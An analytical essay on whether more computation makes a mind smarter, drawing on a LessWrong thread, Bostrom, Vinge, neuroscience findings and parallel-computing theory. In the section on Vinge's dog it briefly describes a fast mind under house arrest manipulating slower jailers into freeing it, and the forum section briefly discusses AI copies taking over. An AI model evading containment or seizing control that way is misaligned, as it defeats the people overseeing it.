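# Whether more computation makes a mind smarter: parallel brains, chickens and large artificial systems

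## The claim about parallel brains and the four changes it confuses

Nerve cells are much slower than the parts of a computer chip, but a human brain makes up for this by having billions of them work at the same time. Some people who think about artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that a mind's power comes from the amount of hardware it has running at once, so anyone who can add hardware can make a mind smarter. Others think this is plainly wrong and use the chicken as their favourite counterexample.

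Both views turn up in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, under an essay called *Why AI may not foom*, which dates from 2012 at the latest. ("Foom" is forum slang for an AI that improves its own design so fast that it soon leaves human ability behind.) The essayist thought there was a decent chance that a self-improving AI would progress smoothly instead, and built a small model to show how. Let u be the quality of the AI's software, h the hardware it has, and r the ease of finding further improvements. Then the software improves at the rate

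du/dt = r × h × u

which is compound interest: u doubles every ln 2 / (r × h) years. The AI's intelligence is the product u × h. Double the hardware and you double the intelligence, and an AI with four times the hardware is "4x as smart".

The essayist's worked example supposes that in 2080, after 80 years of human work, an AI matches all the world's AI researchers combined. So u is 80 and grows by 1 a year, a return of 1.25 percent, and the software takes about 55 years to double (the essay gives 58). That slow pace is reassuring, but in the same model quadrupling h cuts the doubling time to about 14 years.

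The letter h stands for both the speed of the hardware and the amount of it. The essayist assumed that hardware twice as fast should find upgrades twice as fast. Twice as much hardware should do the same if the AI can divide the search perfectly among its machines, which the essayist called a reasonable approximation.

### The chicken replies

One commenter objected that performance seldom grows in proportion to hardware. On many problems, such as route planning, the work grows much faster than the size of the problem, so doubling the hardware makes only slightly larger problems solvable. Someone, apparently the essayist, replied that twice the hardware would not solve problems twice as big but should still solve the same problem twice as fast. They added that human intelligence may itself be a massive parallel search for an approximately best answer.

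The commenter agreed that the brain is highly parallel and added that nobody knows how it forms high-level thoughts. The commenter guessed that it uses some kind of parallel random search, steered by complicated rules of thumb that are partly innate and partly learned. But a brain that ran twice as fast would still not be twice as smart. A chicken brain running 10,000 times faster would not be a superhuman intelligence, and neither would 10,000 chicken brains, even if somebody found a way to wire them together.

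Both claims about chickens appeal to intuition, and neither came with an experiment. The intuition is strong because the model treats intelligence as a product, which implies that more of one factor can always make up for a shortage of another. If a chicken's mental software is one ten-thousandth as good as a person's, then by the formula 10,000 times the hardware makes up the difference exactly. The essay's longer formula for the differences between people and apes has the same property. It multiplies processing speed, the volume of brain tissue for abstract thinking, the density of neurons, the connections per neuron, the propensity for abstraction and the "mental algorithms". So the chicken example is an objection to multiplying the factors more than to hardware as such, since someone can believe that hardware matters a great deal and still deny that it substitutes for everything else.

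### The inference in numbered steps

Computation is serial when its steps happen one after another and each can use the result of the last. It is parallel when different parts carry out different steps at the same time. Ten people can peel a sack of potatoes in about a tenth of the time one person needs, because no potato depends on any other, but they cannot boil a single potato any faster than one person can. Most jobs mix the two. A job's depth is the smallest number of steps that must happen one after another, however many parts work at once. Extra hardware does not reduce the depth, though faster steps finish the job sooner.

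Architecture means how a system's parts are arranged and connected, as distinct from their number or speed. A heuristic is an inborn or learned rule of thumb for finding promising options without examining all of them. For example, someone who has lost their keys might use a heuristic by first checking the coat they wore yesterday.

Nobody in the thread wrote the inference out in full, but a close relative of it has had that treatment. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk that its writer gave with Carl Shulman, a "hardware argument" appears as a list of premises, with variants credited to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and James Martin. Moore's law, the long-running growth in the computing power that a given sum buys, will lead to cheap processors of human-level power by, say, 2040. Those will lead to human-level AI within 30 years, and human-level AI to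 an intelligence explosion. The second premise carries most of the weight, since that is where the argument passes from hardware to minds. The inference from parallel brains makes the same passage:

1. The human brain computes with billions of slow parts working at once.
2. Human intelligence comes from this parallel work: thinking is a very large parallel search for a good answer.
3. Such a search spreads over more hardware with little loss, so n times the hardware does n times the searching in the same time.
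4. A mind that does n times the searching is n times as smart.
5. Therefore more parallel hardware makes a mind smarter, and in proportion.

The commenter with the chickens accepted premise 1 and partly accepted premise 2, but added that if heuristics steer the search, two minds that search equally hard can find very different things, because one is looking in better places.

Premise 3 is not exactly true, because signals take time to travel and so no machine gets perfectly proportional returns. The commenter allowed that a computer of moderate size can come close on certain problems, but also thought that the more complicated the heuristics are, the less of the work can run in parallel. The essay's own example of a bottleneck also counts against the premise. If a programmer spends 5 percent of the working day looking through old code, a tool that makes the looking instantaneous speeds the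 programmer up by only about 5 percent. This follows from Amdahl's law, by which the gain from speeding up one part of a job depends on how much of the time that part was taking. If a share p of a job divides perfectly among n processors and the rest does not divide at all, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast. With p at 95 percent, 10,000 processors make it run just under 20 times as fast.

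Speeding up one chicken's brain tests premise 4 more directly than wiring 10,000 chickens together. It doesn't require dividing the work, so the fast chicken gets the full factor of 10,000 whether or not premise 3 is true. If it is still no smarter, premise 4 is false. With the wired chickens, the same result could mean either that premise 4 is false or that the wiring is inadequate.

### Speed, copies, size and design

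"More hardware" can mean several things, and the conclusion in step 5 does not distinguish them. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of 2014 reading-group notes on a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes a helpful comparison with baking, in which a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Extended slightly, the comparison covers all four changes that the argument confuses.

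| Change | What it alters | In a bakery | In a chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | The same system takes the same steps in less outside time | The baker works twice as fast | Every cell works 10,000 times faster |
| Copies | More instances of one system work on the task | A second baker arrives with the same training | 10,000 brains, separate or in communication |
| Size | One system has more parts | A bigger oven and bench allow a bigger cake | One brain with more cells |
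| Design or training | The parts connect differently, or the system has learned something else | The baker takes a pastry course | Different wiring, or a different upbringing |

Speed and copies are easy to confuse because both can supply the same number of working hours. A commenter under *Why AI may not foom* separated them with three cases: one smart person with 100 days to solve a problem, 100 smart people with one day, and 1,000 smart people with one day. The commenter expected the single person to beat the hundred on most tasks, and probably the thousand too, because most problems do not divide that well. Someone with 100 days can spend the second day building on what they found on the first.

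*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. Groups also have to spend time communicating, and no member gets any faster. Their members do know different things and try different approaches, but *Superintelligence 5* describes this variety as only a weak advantage for groups in general, because one fast mind could try the same approaches in turn. Exact copies of a single chicken would start without this variety.

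Size is harder to define. In another forum argument, about whether one could scale a worm's brain up into something clever, a participant compared two kinds of program. The first kind splits its work into threads, streams of instructions that different processors can run at the same time. With more processors, it finishes sooner but gives the same output, apart from differences such as rounding errors. The second kind calculates an approximation and has a setting for how finely it divides the problem, much as a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. A finer setting takes more computation and gives a better answer. The participant asked what the equivalent setting is in a worm's brain.

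The obvious quantity to increase is the number of neurons, and the other side replied that most neural network models have that number as a variable. But the number doesn't specify how to build the larger brain, such as whether to replace every neuron with two and connect them the same way. The other side said only that this would depend on the model. The question also matters for real animals, because a species with a larger brain usually has a brain that is organized somewhat differently, so comparing two species mixes the effects of size and design.

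### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's chapter describes three forms of superintelligence that such changes could produce. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of smaller intellects that interact, so it does best on tasks that can be split into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, whether or not it is faster or better at the things they can do. Bostrom explains this last form by the difference between humans and other animals, which is also the subject of the chicken objection.

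Speeding up a mind leads to the first form, and copying it leads to the second. Making it larger has no corresponding form in this scheme. A larger brain might do the same work faster or do something new, and only evidence about actual brains and machines can settle which.

The chapter may give the hardware view some support, but only for minds that can already design other minds. The three forms differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks each is good at, but they have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. A very fast human-like mind, for example, might spend what felt like centuries designing a better kind of mind. A chicken can't design minds, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

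The LessWrong thread similarly moved from speed to copies. One participant accepted the point about the chicken but asked about an AI that was already at human level and then ran 10 or 100 times faster, which seemed dangerous enough to them whether or not it was called superhuman. The answer was that it would be about as powerful as a team of 10 or 100 people, or a little more, and that 100 people are not going to take over the world. Others replied that such an AI could also copy itself, and that perfectly coordinated copies would not behave like an ordinary crowd.

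### What "smarter" means

A smarter system may solve more problems per hour, solve harder problems that it could not have solved before in any amount of time, or handle a wider range of problems. The people in the thread did not all mean the same thing by "smarter". When pressed, the essayist explained that "intelligence" in the essay meant the ability to do AI research and program AIs, which the model measures by progress per year, so "4x as smart" means doing four times as much research in a year. A researcher who thinks four times faster is 4x as smart in this sense almost by definition, as long as the research does not have to wait for slow experiments.

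The commenter who wrote about chickens clearly meant harder problems. Another participant explained the difference by pointing out that someone given 100 days for a task instead of one still can't do it if it is beyond their capabilities.

A good part of the disagreement is therefore about what a word means. The rest is a real disagreement about whether research depends mostly on hours worked or on steps that some minds never take. One commenter held the second view, arguing that a really intelligent person can have an insight in seconds that a thousand dim people would not reach in hours.

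Deadlines make greater speed slightly harder to distinguish from greater ability. Someone with only one day can't solve a problem that takes them 100 days, but could if they thought a hundred times faster. An observer who saw only the results might say that the faster mind had become able to solve harder problems. The chicken objection is strongest when there is no deadline and the slower mind would never have solved the problem.

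### Whether there is one scale

"4x as smart" also assumes that intelligence is a quantity that can be multiplied. The technology writer Kevin Kelly denies this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He argues that if intelligence were a single dimension, it should be possible to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla along it, but no scientific evidence supports such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could match, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly prefers to think of many kinds of mind, and he lists a human-like mind that merely answers faster separately from a global mind composed of millions of dumb minds working together.

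The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the case more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many different environments. This ability comes in degrees, but it varies along a great many dimensions, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight all the goals and environments into one figure. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, about equally plausible, might give it a very different number. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", a mind whose strengths and weaknesses do not follow the familiar human pattern, with superhuman performance at some tasks and poor performance at others that look easy. An obvious blunder therefore does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, nor does a high score on one kind of test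 justify assuming broad ability.

Kelly goes further and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, but this doesn't follow. If one mind can do everything another can and more, it is smarter however we weight the tasks. Even when each mind can do things the other can't, one sometimes comes out ahead under most weightings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. But the "n times" in premise 4 makes no sense without a scale, because there is nothing for n to multiply. This leaves the more modest claim that a mind that does more searching will solve some problems it could not solve before. We can test that claim one kind of problem at a time.

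## The human brain: parallel parts and step-by-step thought

Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, gives round figures for the human brain of 100 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 connections and firing perhaps 100 times a second. (A neuron fires when it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons.) A single computer processor performs billions of operations a second.

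Vision is the clearest example of many neurons working at once. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, describe how the retina sends out a million signals, each computed from a small part of the image. The first visual area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, then processes the image in about 10,000 modules working in parallel, each with roughly 100,000 neurons handling one small patch of the scene. If all thinking worked this way, the case for adding hardware would be quite good.

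### The 100-step argument

The slowness of neurons also limits how the brain can organise its work. In the early 1980s, most models of the mind imitated conventional serial computers. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), Feldman and Ballard instead proposed large networks of simple units, and supported the proposal with some basic arithmetic.

A person can recognise a familiar face and react to it in about half a second. In that time, a neuron that fires 100 to 200 times a second can fire only 50 to 100 times. The brain must therefore recognise the face in at most about 100 successive steps, although millions of neurons may take part in each step. An ordinary computer program does very little in 100 steps. Feldman concludes that a brain organised like a standard computer, which interprets one instruction after another, would be too slow by many orders of magnitude.

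Half a second includes the time it takes to move a finger. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System*, looked for a signal that came before the movement. They showed people photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 milliseconds, and asked them to decide whether it contained an animal. Electrical recordings from the scalp began to differ between animal and non-animal pictures about 150 milliseconds after the flash, which is time for only 15 to 30 steps. Johnson and Olshausen (2003) argued that this early difference comes from simple visual features and that the signal for recognition arrives later, within about 300 milliseconds of the flash, which is still time for no more than 60 steps.

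The argument applies only to quick judgements. Someone who thinks for a minute has time for 6,000 to 12,000 steps, and people can think about a problem for years.

It also suggests a reason for all the parallel hardware, though one that gives the hardware view little support. A method with few steps often needs more parts. A machine that has to find the sine of any angle in two steps needs an enormous table of precomputed answers, but one that can take 200 steps can calculate it with almost no table. Because neurons are slow, evolution could only use methods with few steps for quick judgements, even if a longer method would have needed far fewer neurons. The brain may need billions of parts partly because each one is slow, in which case we can't infer much from their number about how many parts a faster machine would need.

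Even 100 billion neurons are too few for a brain that tries every possibility. Feldman imagines a brain with a separate neuron for each pair of points in the retina, to check for a line between them. A million fibres leave each eye, which makes a trillion pairs by his count, or half a trillion if we count each pair once. Either way, this one small task would need more neurons than the brain has. A real visual system has to be selective about the combinations it checks, and that selectivity depends more on its design than its size.

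### One decision at a time

Deliberate thinking seems very different from vision. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people try to do two easy tasks at once.

In a typical dual-task experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low, then sees a letter and presses a key to identify it. If a full second passes between the tone and the letter, both responses take their usual time. As the gap gets shorter, the response to the letter gets slower, a delay psychologists call the psychological refractory period. Harold Pashler reviewed decades of such experiments in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994) and concluded that there is a central bottleneck. People can take in the letter while they are still dealing with the tone, but they can't choose a response to the letter until they have chosen one to the tone.

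Experimenters can find out which part of the task has to wait. Suppose they make the letter so faint that it takes an extra 50 milliseconds to see. When the letter comes long after the tone, the response is 50 milliseconds later. When it comes right after the tone, the faintness barely delays the response, because the person would have spent that time waiting anyway. But if the experimenters make it harder to choose the right key, the response is delayed by the full extra time even at the shortest gaps. So a person can see the letter while still busy with the tone, but has to wait before choosing the key.

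Some psychologists doubt that this limit is fixed. Schumacher and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, found that after practice some people could do two such tasks at once with almost no delay. The tasks used different senses and different kinds of response. The bottleneck may be partly a strategy that people can drop, or practice may make the choosing stage so short that the wait is hard to detect.

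Either way, these tasks were very simple, and people had practised them until they were routine. Harder thinking seems to stay serial even in experts. Zheng and Meister report that chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although following many lines of play at once would be a huge advantage. People at a party likewise follow only one conversation at a time, even though the auditory system handles different sound frequencies in parallel.

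### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister also estimate how much information gets through. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If a person might take any of several actions, and action i has probability p_i, then the uncertainty about what they will do is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

For a task done without errors, the rate is this uncertainty divided by the time taken. The task determines which differences count. For a typist, hitting a different key is a different action, but hitting the same key slightly harder is not.

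An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister also consider blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, because finger speed might explain the typist's low rate. Competitors study the cube first and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives just under 12 bits a second for the studying alone. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised binary digits took in about 5. By contrast, the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second, about 100 million times the typist's rate.

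Other measurements are higher. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech, though they think the true figure for speech is lower because language is redundant. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the 10-bit figure as contested and puts cognition at about 52 bits a second. That fivefold difference is still tiny compared with the factor of 100 million.

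A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the body does. In a 2025 news item from Case Western Reserve University, where he works, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Paradromics, a brain implant company, calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times a second.

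This calculation treats every joint as moving independently, which isn't how people walk. It also counts differences that don't matter to what the person is trying to do. The 10-bit rate covers only the distinctions that change the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. So the two figures measure different things, and the lower one is more relevant to deliberate thought.

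However, the figure measures a mind's output, not the work behind it. A chess player who picks one of 32 equally likely moves produces five bits, whether the choice takes a second or ten minutes, and so does a computer that examines a billion positions first. A brain could therefore run an enormous parallel search behind every decision and still have a low rate. The experiments with tones and letters are better evidence that the brain has to make decisions one at a time, but they don't show what the neurons do during a single decision either.

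Zheng and Meister find the number of neurons puzzling for the same reason. A simulated circuit with only 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions in monkeys. The human prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. Yet people can't think about even a few things at once. Meister told Scientific American that the reason is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about". The brain already seems to have enough neurons for many trains of thought but has only one, which is a problem for the idea that more neurons provide more thinking.

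### Thought as sampling

In the forum thread, the commenter who wrote about chickens guessed that the brain thinks by random search guided by heuristics. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) developed a similar idea in *Burn-in, Bias, and the Rationality of Anchoring*. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to its starting point. For example, someone estimating when George Washington became president might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and adjust upwards, but stop before reaching 1789.

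In the model, a mind starts with a guess and repeatedly makes small random changes to it. It always keeps a new guess that fits its knowledge better, and sometimes keeps one that fits worse, though less often the worse it fits. Statisticians call this procedure the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. If it runs for long enough, it visits each possible answer roughly in proportion to its probability, but its early guesses are still close to the starting point. Because time is valuable, it can be rational to stop early and accept some bias toward the starting point. Lieder and colleagues compared the model with published data on how people estimate numbers and found that human anchoring was consistent with it.

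This is a kind of search, but a sequential one, because each guess modifies the one before. Suppose the starting guess is too low by 100 and each step removes, on average, a tenth of the remaining error. After ten steps, the average guess is still too low by about 35. If 10,000 copies start from the same guess and take ten steps each, averaging their answers removes nearly all the random scatter, but the result is still too low by about 35. A single copy that takes 50 steps has an average error of about 0.5, though its individual answers will still have some scatter.

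Copies that started from different guesses could do better, because some of their errors would cancel out. Other sampling methods draw each guess independently, so they spread easily over more hardware. Lieder and colleagues offer the algorithm only as a metaphor for what the mind does, so their results don't show which kind of sampling the brain uses. But the model does show that thinking could be a random search and still gain little from extra copies.

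### One repeated circuit or many specialised parts

Building a bigger brain also requires knowing what to add. In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex repeats much the same circuit in small columns that run through its thickness. On this view, visual and auditory areas differ mainly because they receive different inputs.

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to brain theory, developed the idea in *On Intelligence* (2004) and *A Thousand Brains* (2021). *A Thousand Brains* proposes that thousands of columns each learn their own models of objects, then in effect vote on which object is present. If this is right, a brain with more columns can learn more models, and adding columns is a fairly clear way to make a larger mind.

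Experiments on ferrets support the idea that the cortex repeats a similar circuit across its areas. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. But their map was less orderly than the one in a normal visual cortex, so the original wiring still made some difference.

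Other neuroscientists think the similarities are superficial. In *The Atoms of Neural Computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) suggested that the cortex may use a range of elementary operations and combine them differently in different areas. Zheng and Meister note that the first visual area and the prefrontal cortex have about the same number of neurons and very similar circuits, yet the visual area runs 10,000 modules in parallel while the prefrontal cortex seems to handle a few slow variables for one task at a time. They find it hard to believe that such similar tissue works in such different ways. They wonder whether the prefrontal cortex has thousands of small modules for different tiny tasks, which experiments with very simple tasks would miss, but they admit that this is very speculative.

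Specialised areas could also be a side effect of brain size. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that larger brains have more distinct areas. In the article, the theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi explains that neurons in a larger brain can't each connect to as large a share of the others, so neurons with similar jobs form tight groups with few long connections between them. In his view, having more areas doesn't mean a brain is smarter.

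The dispute is still open, but even if Mountcastle and Hawkins are right, that isn't enough to support the hardware view. New columns also have to get the right connections and learn something useful. If 10,000 more columns vote on whether an object is a cup, they may identify it more reliably, but reasoning about what to do with the cup takes further steps.

### Work and depth

Computer scientists have a simple way to calculate what extra processors can do. Let W be the work, the total number of steps in a job, and let D be its depth. Suppose that every step takes one unit of time. Then p processors need at least W/p units, since they can do only p steps at a time. They also need at least D units, since that many steps have to happen in order. Richard Brent showed in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) that they can come close to these limits:

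time on p processors ≤ W/p + D

This holds because the steps can be sorted into D layers, each using only results from earlier layers. If a layer has w steps, p processors can finish it in w/p units, rounded up to a whole number, which is less than w/p + 1. The total over all D layers is therefore less than W/p + D.

Take a job with a million steps and a depth of 100:

| Processors | Longest time needed |
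|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 10,100 |
| 10,000 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 101 |
| Any larger number | never less than 100 |

The first 10,000 processors make the job at least 5,000 times as fast. The next 990,000 can at most halve the remaining time, and after that there is almost nothing left to gain. If the million steps had a depth of 500,000, no number of processors could even make the job more than twice as fast. (Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in terms of shares of the running time.)

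A single processor can get the same answer as a parallel machine by doing the machine's operations one at a time, but it takes longer. If recognising a picture takes a billion neurons 100 steps, and every neuron adds up 10,000 inputs in each step, that makes 10¹⁵ additions. A processor that does a billion additions a second would need a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, to do what the brain did in half a second.

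Adding neurons can't substitute for a faster processor when the steps of a calculation must follow one another. A million such steps would take neurons that fire 200 times a second at least 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, however many neurons there are, while the processor would need a thousandth of a second.

The depth of a job often depends on the method, so a job can look more serial than it is. Adding up a million numbers one at a time takes 999,999 additions in a row. With enough helpers, you can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, and finish in 20 rounds. So before we attribute a calculation's slowness to its depth, we need some reason to think that nobody will find a shallower method.

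The theory of P-completeness gives a reason to think that some problems must be solved largely step by step. The class P contains the problems that a serial computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Addition and sorting are in P, and both can be done in very few parallel steps. The P-complete problems are the problems in P that look hardest to parallelise. A parallel computer can quickly translate any problem in P into any P-complete one, so a very fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give us a very fast parallel method for every problem in P. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

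One P-complete problem is working out the output of a circuit of simple logic gates, where some gates take their inputs from the outputs of others. Another, which looks a lot like ordinary reasoning, is working out whether a conclusion follows from some facts and a list of rules such as "if A and B are true, then C is true". If the conclusion is only three rules away from the facts, many processors can find it almost at once. But in the hard cases, the rules form a long chain in which each one depends on the result of an earlier one, and nobody knows a general way to skip most of the chain.

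These results apply to the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows. Extra processors can still save a lot of time on P-complete problems, and a person may not need an exact answer. But the theory gives good reason to think that some reasoning takes many sequential steps because of the problem itself, and that a better arrangement of parallel parts wouldn't reduce them to a few.

### Larger and faster brains

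Brent's bound assumes that sending a result from one processor to another takes no time or resources. In a brain, this communication takes time, space and energy. The human brain is about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, and communication accounts for 80 percent of the cortex's energy use, according to *The Limits of Intelligence*.

Species with larger brains generally have larger neurons that sit further apart, so signals have to travel further along the axons, the long fibres that carry spikes from one cell to another. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. These delays lengthen each step, so although a larger brain has more parts, it may complete fewer steps in a row in the same time.

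Thicker axons carry signals faster but use more energy. To double the speed of its signals, an axon must be four times as wide, which takes four times the energy. Thick axons also take up space and push other parts of the brain further apart. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski points out that if the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain grew enough to avoid any loss of connections or speed, it would force the halves so far apart that the benefit would disappear. Brains compromise, and as they get larger, wiring takes up a growing share of their volume.

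Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they would also be noisier. A neuron produces a spike by opening ion channels, tiny valves in its membrane, and heat can make a channel open at random. One random opening has little effect in a neuron with many channels, but it can trigger a spike in a very thin axon, which has few. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain already produce about six accidental spikes a second, and if they were slightly thinner they would produce more than 100. Stiffer channels would open at random less often but take more energy to open.

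Laughlin expects diminishing returns from adding brain tissue, but he doesn't think there is a hard limit on what brains can do. The diminishing returns come from the constraints of cells and membranes, and computers have different constraints.

### Which premises survive

The first premise of the inference, that the brain computes with billions of slow parts at once, is true. The second, that human intelligence comes from a very large parallel search, is at best half true. This description fits recognizing an animal in a photograph quite well. But deliberate thought seems to be a chain of decisions, and people who consider their options one at a time are not doing one huge parallel search, even if each decision involves many neurons.

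The third premise, that the search spreads over more hardware with little loss, fails for this chain of steps. More hardware might improve individual steps, for example by helping a chess player recognise a promising move, but it can't carry out a step before the result that step depends on is available. More parallel hardware still helps with the parts of thinking where many steps can run at once and few have to wait for others, as long as the new parts have suitable connections and useful work to do. Faster hardware avoids this limit because it shortens every step.

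## A dog or a chicken run thousands of times faster

One way to explore whether speed makes a mind smarter is to imagine speeding up a mind that isn't very smart. People used dogs in this thought experiment well before anyone on LessWrong used chickens.

### Vinge's dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge discussed whether people could safely lock up a machine more intelligent than themselves. He asked readers to imagine being under house arrest, with jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely think of advice for the jailers that also happened to set the prisoners free. Vinge called this kind of mind, human in its abilities but much faster, "weakly superhuman".

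He thought that "strong superhumanity" would take more than a faster clock, though he found it hard to say what it would be like. To show the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expected the answer to be no, but added that we might see something different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

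Vinge left this aside out of the magazine version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), but it is an important concession. Extra speed may help an ordinary dog very little and a slightly better dog a great deal, because the better dog could make use of a thousand years. So the thought experiment shows only that the value of speed depends on the mind's design.

Vinge later applied the same idea to people, in an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). If someone copied human minds into computers and raised the clock rate, Vinge wrote, these people would not become much greater within themselves, and even immortality would leave them within "the compass of the original blueprint". They would still look superhuman to everyone outside.

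The claim about the chicken is weaker than the one about the dog. Vinge doubted that a fast dog would have any human insight, while the commenter on LessWrong said only that a chicken running 10,000 times faster wouldn't be a superhuman intelligence. The commenter could be right even if the fast chicken were a good deal smarter than an ordinary one.

### Ten years in nine hours

Ten years is about 87,660 hours, so a chicken running 10,000 times faster would live through ten years in 8 hours and 46 minutes. Vinge gave no speed for his dog, but at the million-fold speed in his house arrest example, the dog's thousand years would take about the same time.

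| | 10,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| One second outside feels like | 2 hours 47 minutes | 11.6 days |
| One day outside feels like | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| Ten years of life take | 8 hours 46 minutes | 5 minutes 16 seconds |
| A thousand years of life take | 36.5 days | 8 hours 46 minutes |

These years would be very strange for a chicken in an ordinary farmyard. A grain of corn takes a fifth of a second to fall 20 centimetres, which would feel like 34 minutes to the chicken. Its legs would hardly seem to move. It would have plenty of time to notice a fox, but it could still only run away at its usual speed.

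To give the chicken anything like ten years of normal life, we would also have to simulate the farmyard and run it just as fast. The chicken would then have the same experiences as one that lives for ten years at normal speed. Some chickens live that long, and nobody has reported that they start to reason like people. The fast chicken would learn everything sooner in real time, but it would end up knowing the same things.

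A chicken might learn more in a simulation with puzzles and a patient teacher than it would in a farmyard. The extra learning would come from the education, and the speed would only let us see the results within a day.

Vinge's thousand years are harder to judge, because no dog has lived that long. The dog's memory might fill up. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge argues that no mind can live forever at the same capacity, because within a few thousand years it would be repeating itself like a looped tape.

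A memory of n bits can be in at most 2ⁿ different states, so a mind that follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps and then repeat itself exactly. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so no brain would ever reach that limit. In practice, the dog might begin to forget old lessons as fast as it learned new ones, and nobody knows when that would happen.

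People can get around this by writing things down. A mathematician can fill a notebook, forget most of it, and come back a year later to build on one of the results. A dog can't write, so even in its thousandth year it can build only on what it still remembers.

### Quality and quantity

Four years after Vinge's essay, Bostrom (1997) asked an email list in *Genius dogs* whether enough extra speed alone would turn a human brain into a superintelligence, and whether it would do the same for a dog's brain.

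Anders Sandberg (1997), a Swedish researcher, replied that we should distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Qualitative intelligence is the ability to come up with good solutions to problems. Quantitative intelligence is the ability to solve many problems in a certain time. Speeding up a mind increases only its quantitative intelligence, so a dog in a computer will remain a dog even if it lives for millennia. (Bostrom's later book makes much the same distinction, between speed and quality superintelligence.)

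Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), who later founded LessWrong, thought that whether a fast enough brain is superintelligent depends on what "intelligence" means. It is if intelligence means the number of calculations per second, but not if it means what he called "smartness".

Sandberg's distinction is useful, but the two kinds of intelligence overlap when there is a deadline. Most people write a better essay in a month than in an hour, because they have time to notice what is wrong with the first draft. Extra time helps until they can find nothing more to fix. Sandberg must think that dogs very soon reach the point where extra time stops helping.

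### Twenty poodles and a tape

Bostrom's own answer relied on a result about computers. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads one symbol at a time from a long tape. It follows a fixed table of rules that determine what it writes, which way it moves and which rule it uses next. According to Church's thesis, which most computer scientists accept, such a machine can do any calculation that any mechanical procedure can do.

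His argument has four steps:

1. Any person of normal intelligence can follow a Turing machine's rules, given enough scrap paper, time and patience.
2. A Turing machine can do whatever a brain does, and whatever a finite superintelligence would do.
3. So there is some set of rules that would produce a superintelligence's answers.
4. A person who followed those rules fast enough would produce the same answers just as quickly.

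Bostrom set aside the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that brains do something no computer can. He also guessed that the right program might be short enough to memorise.

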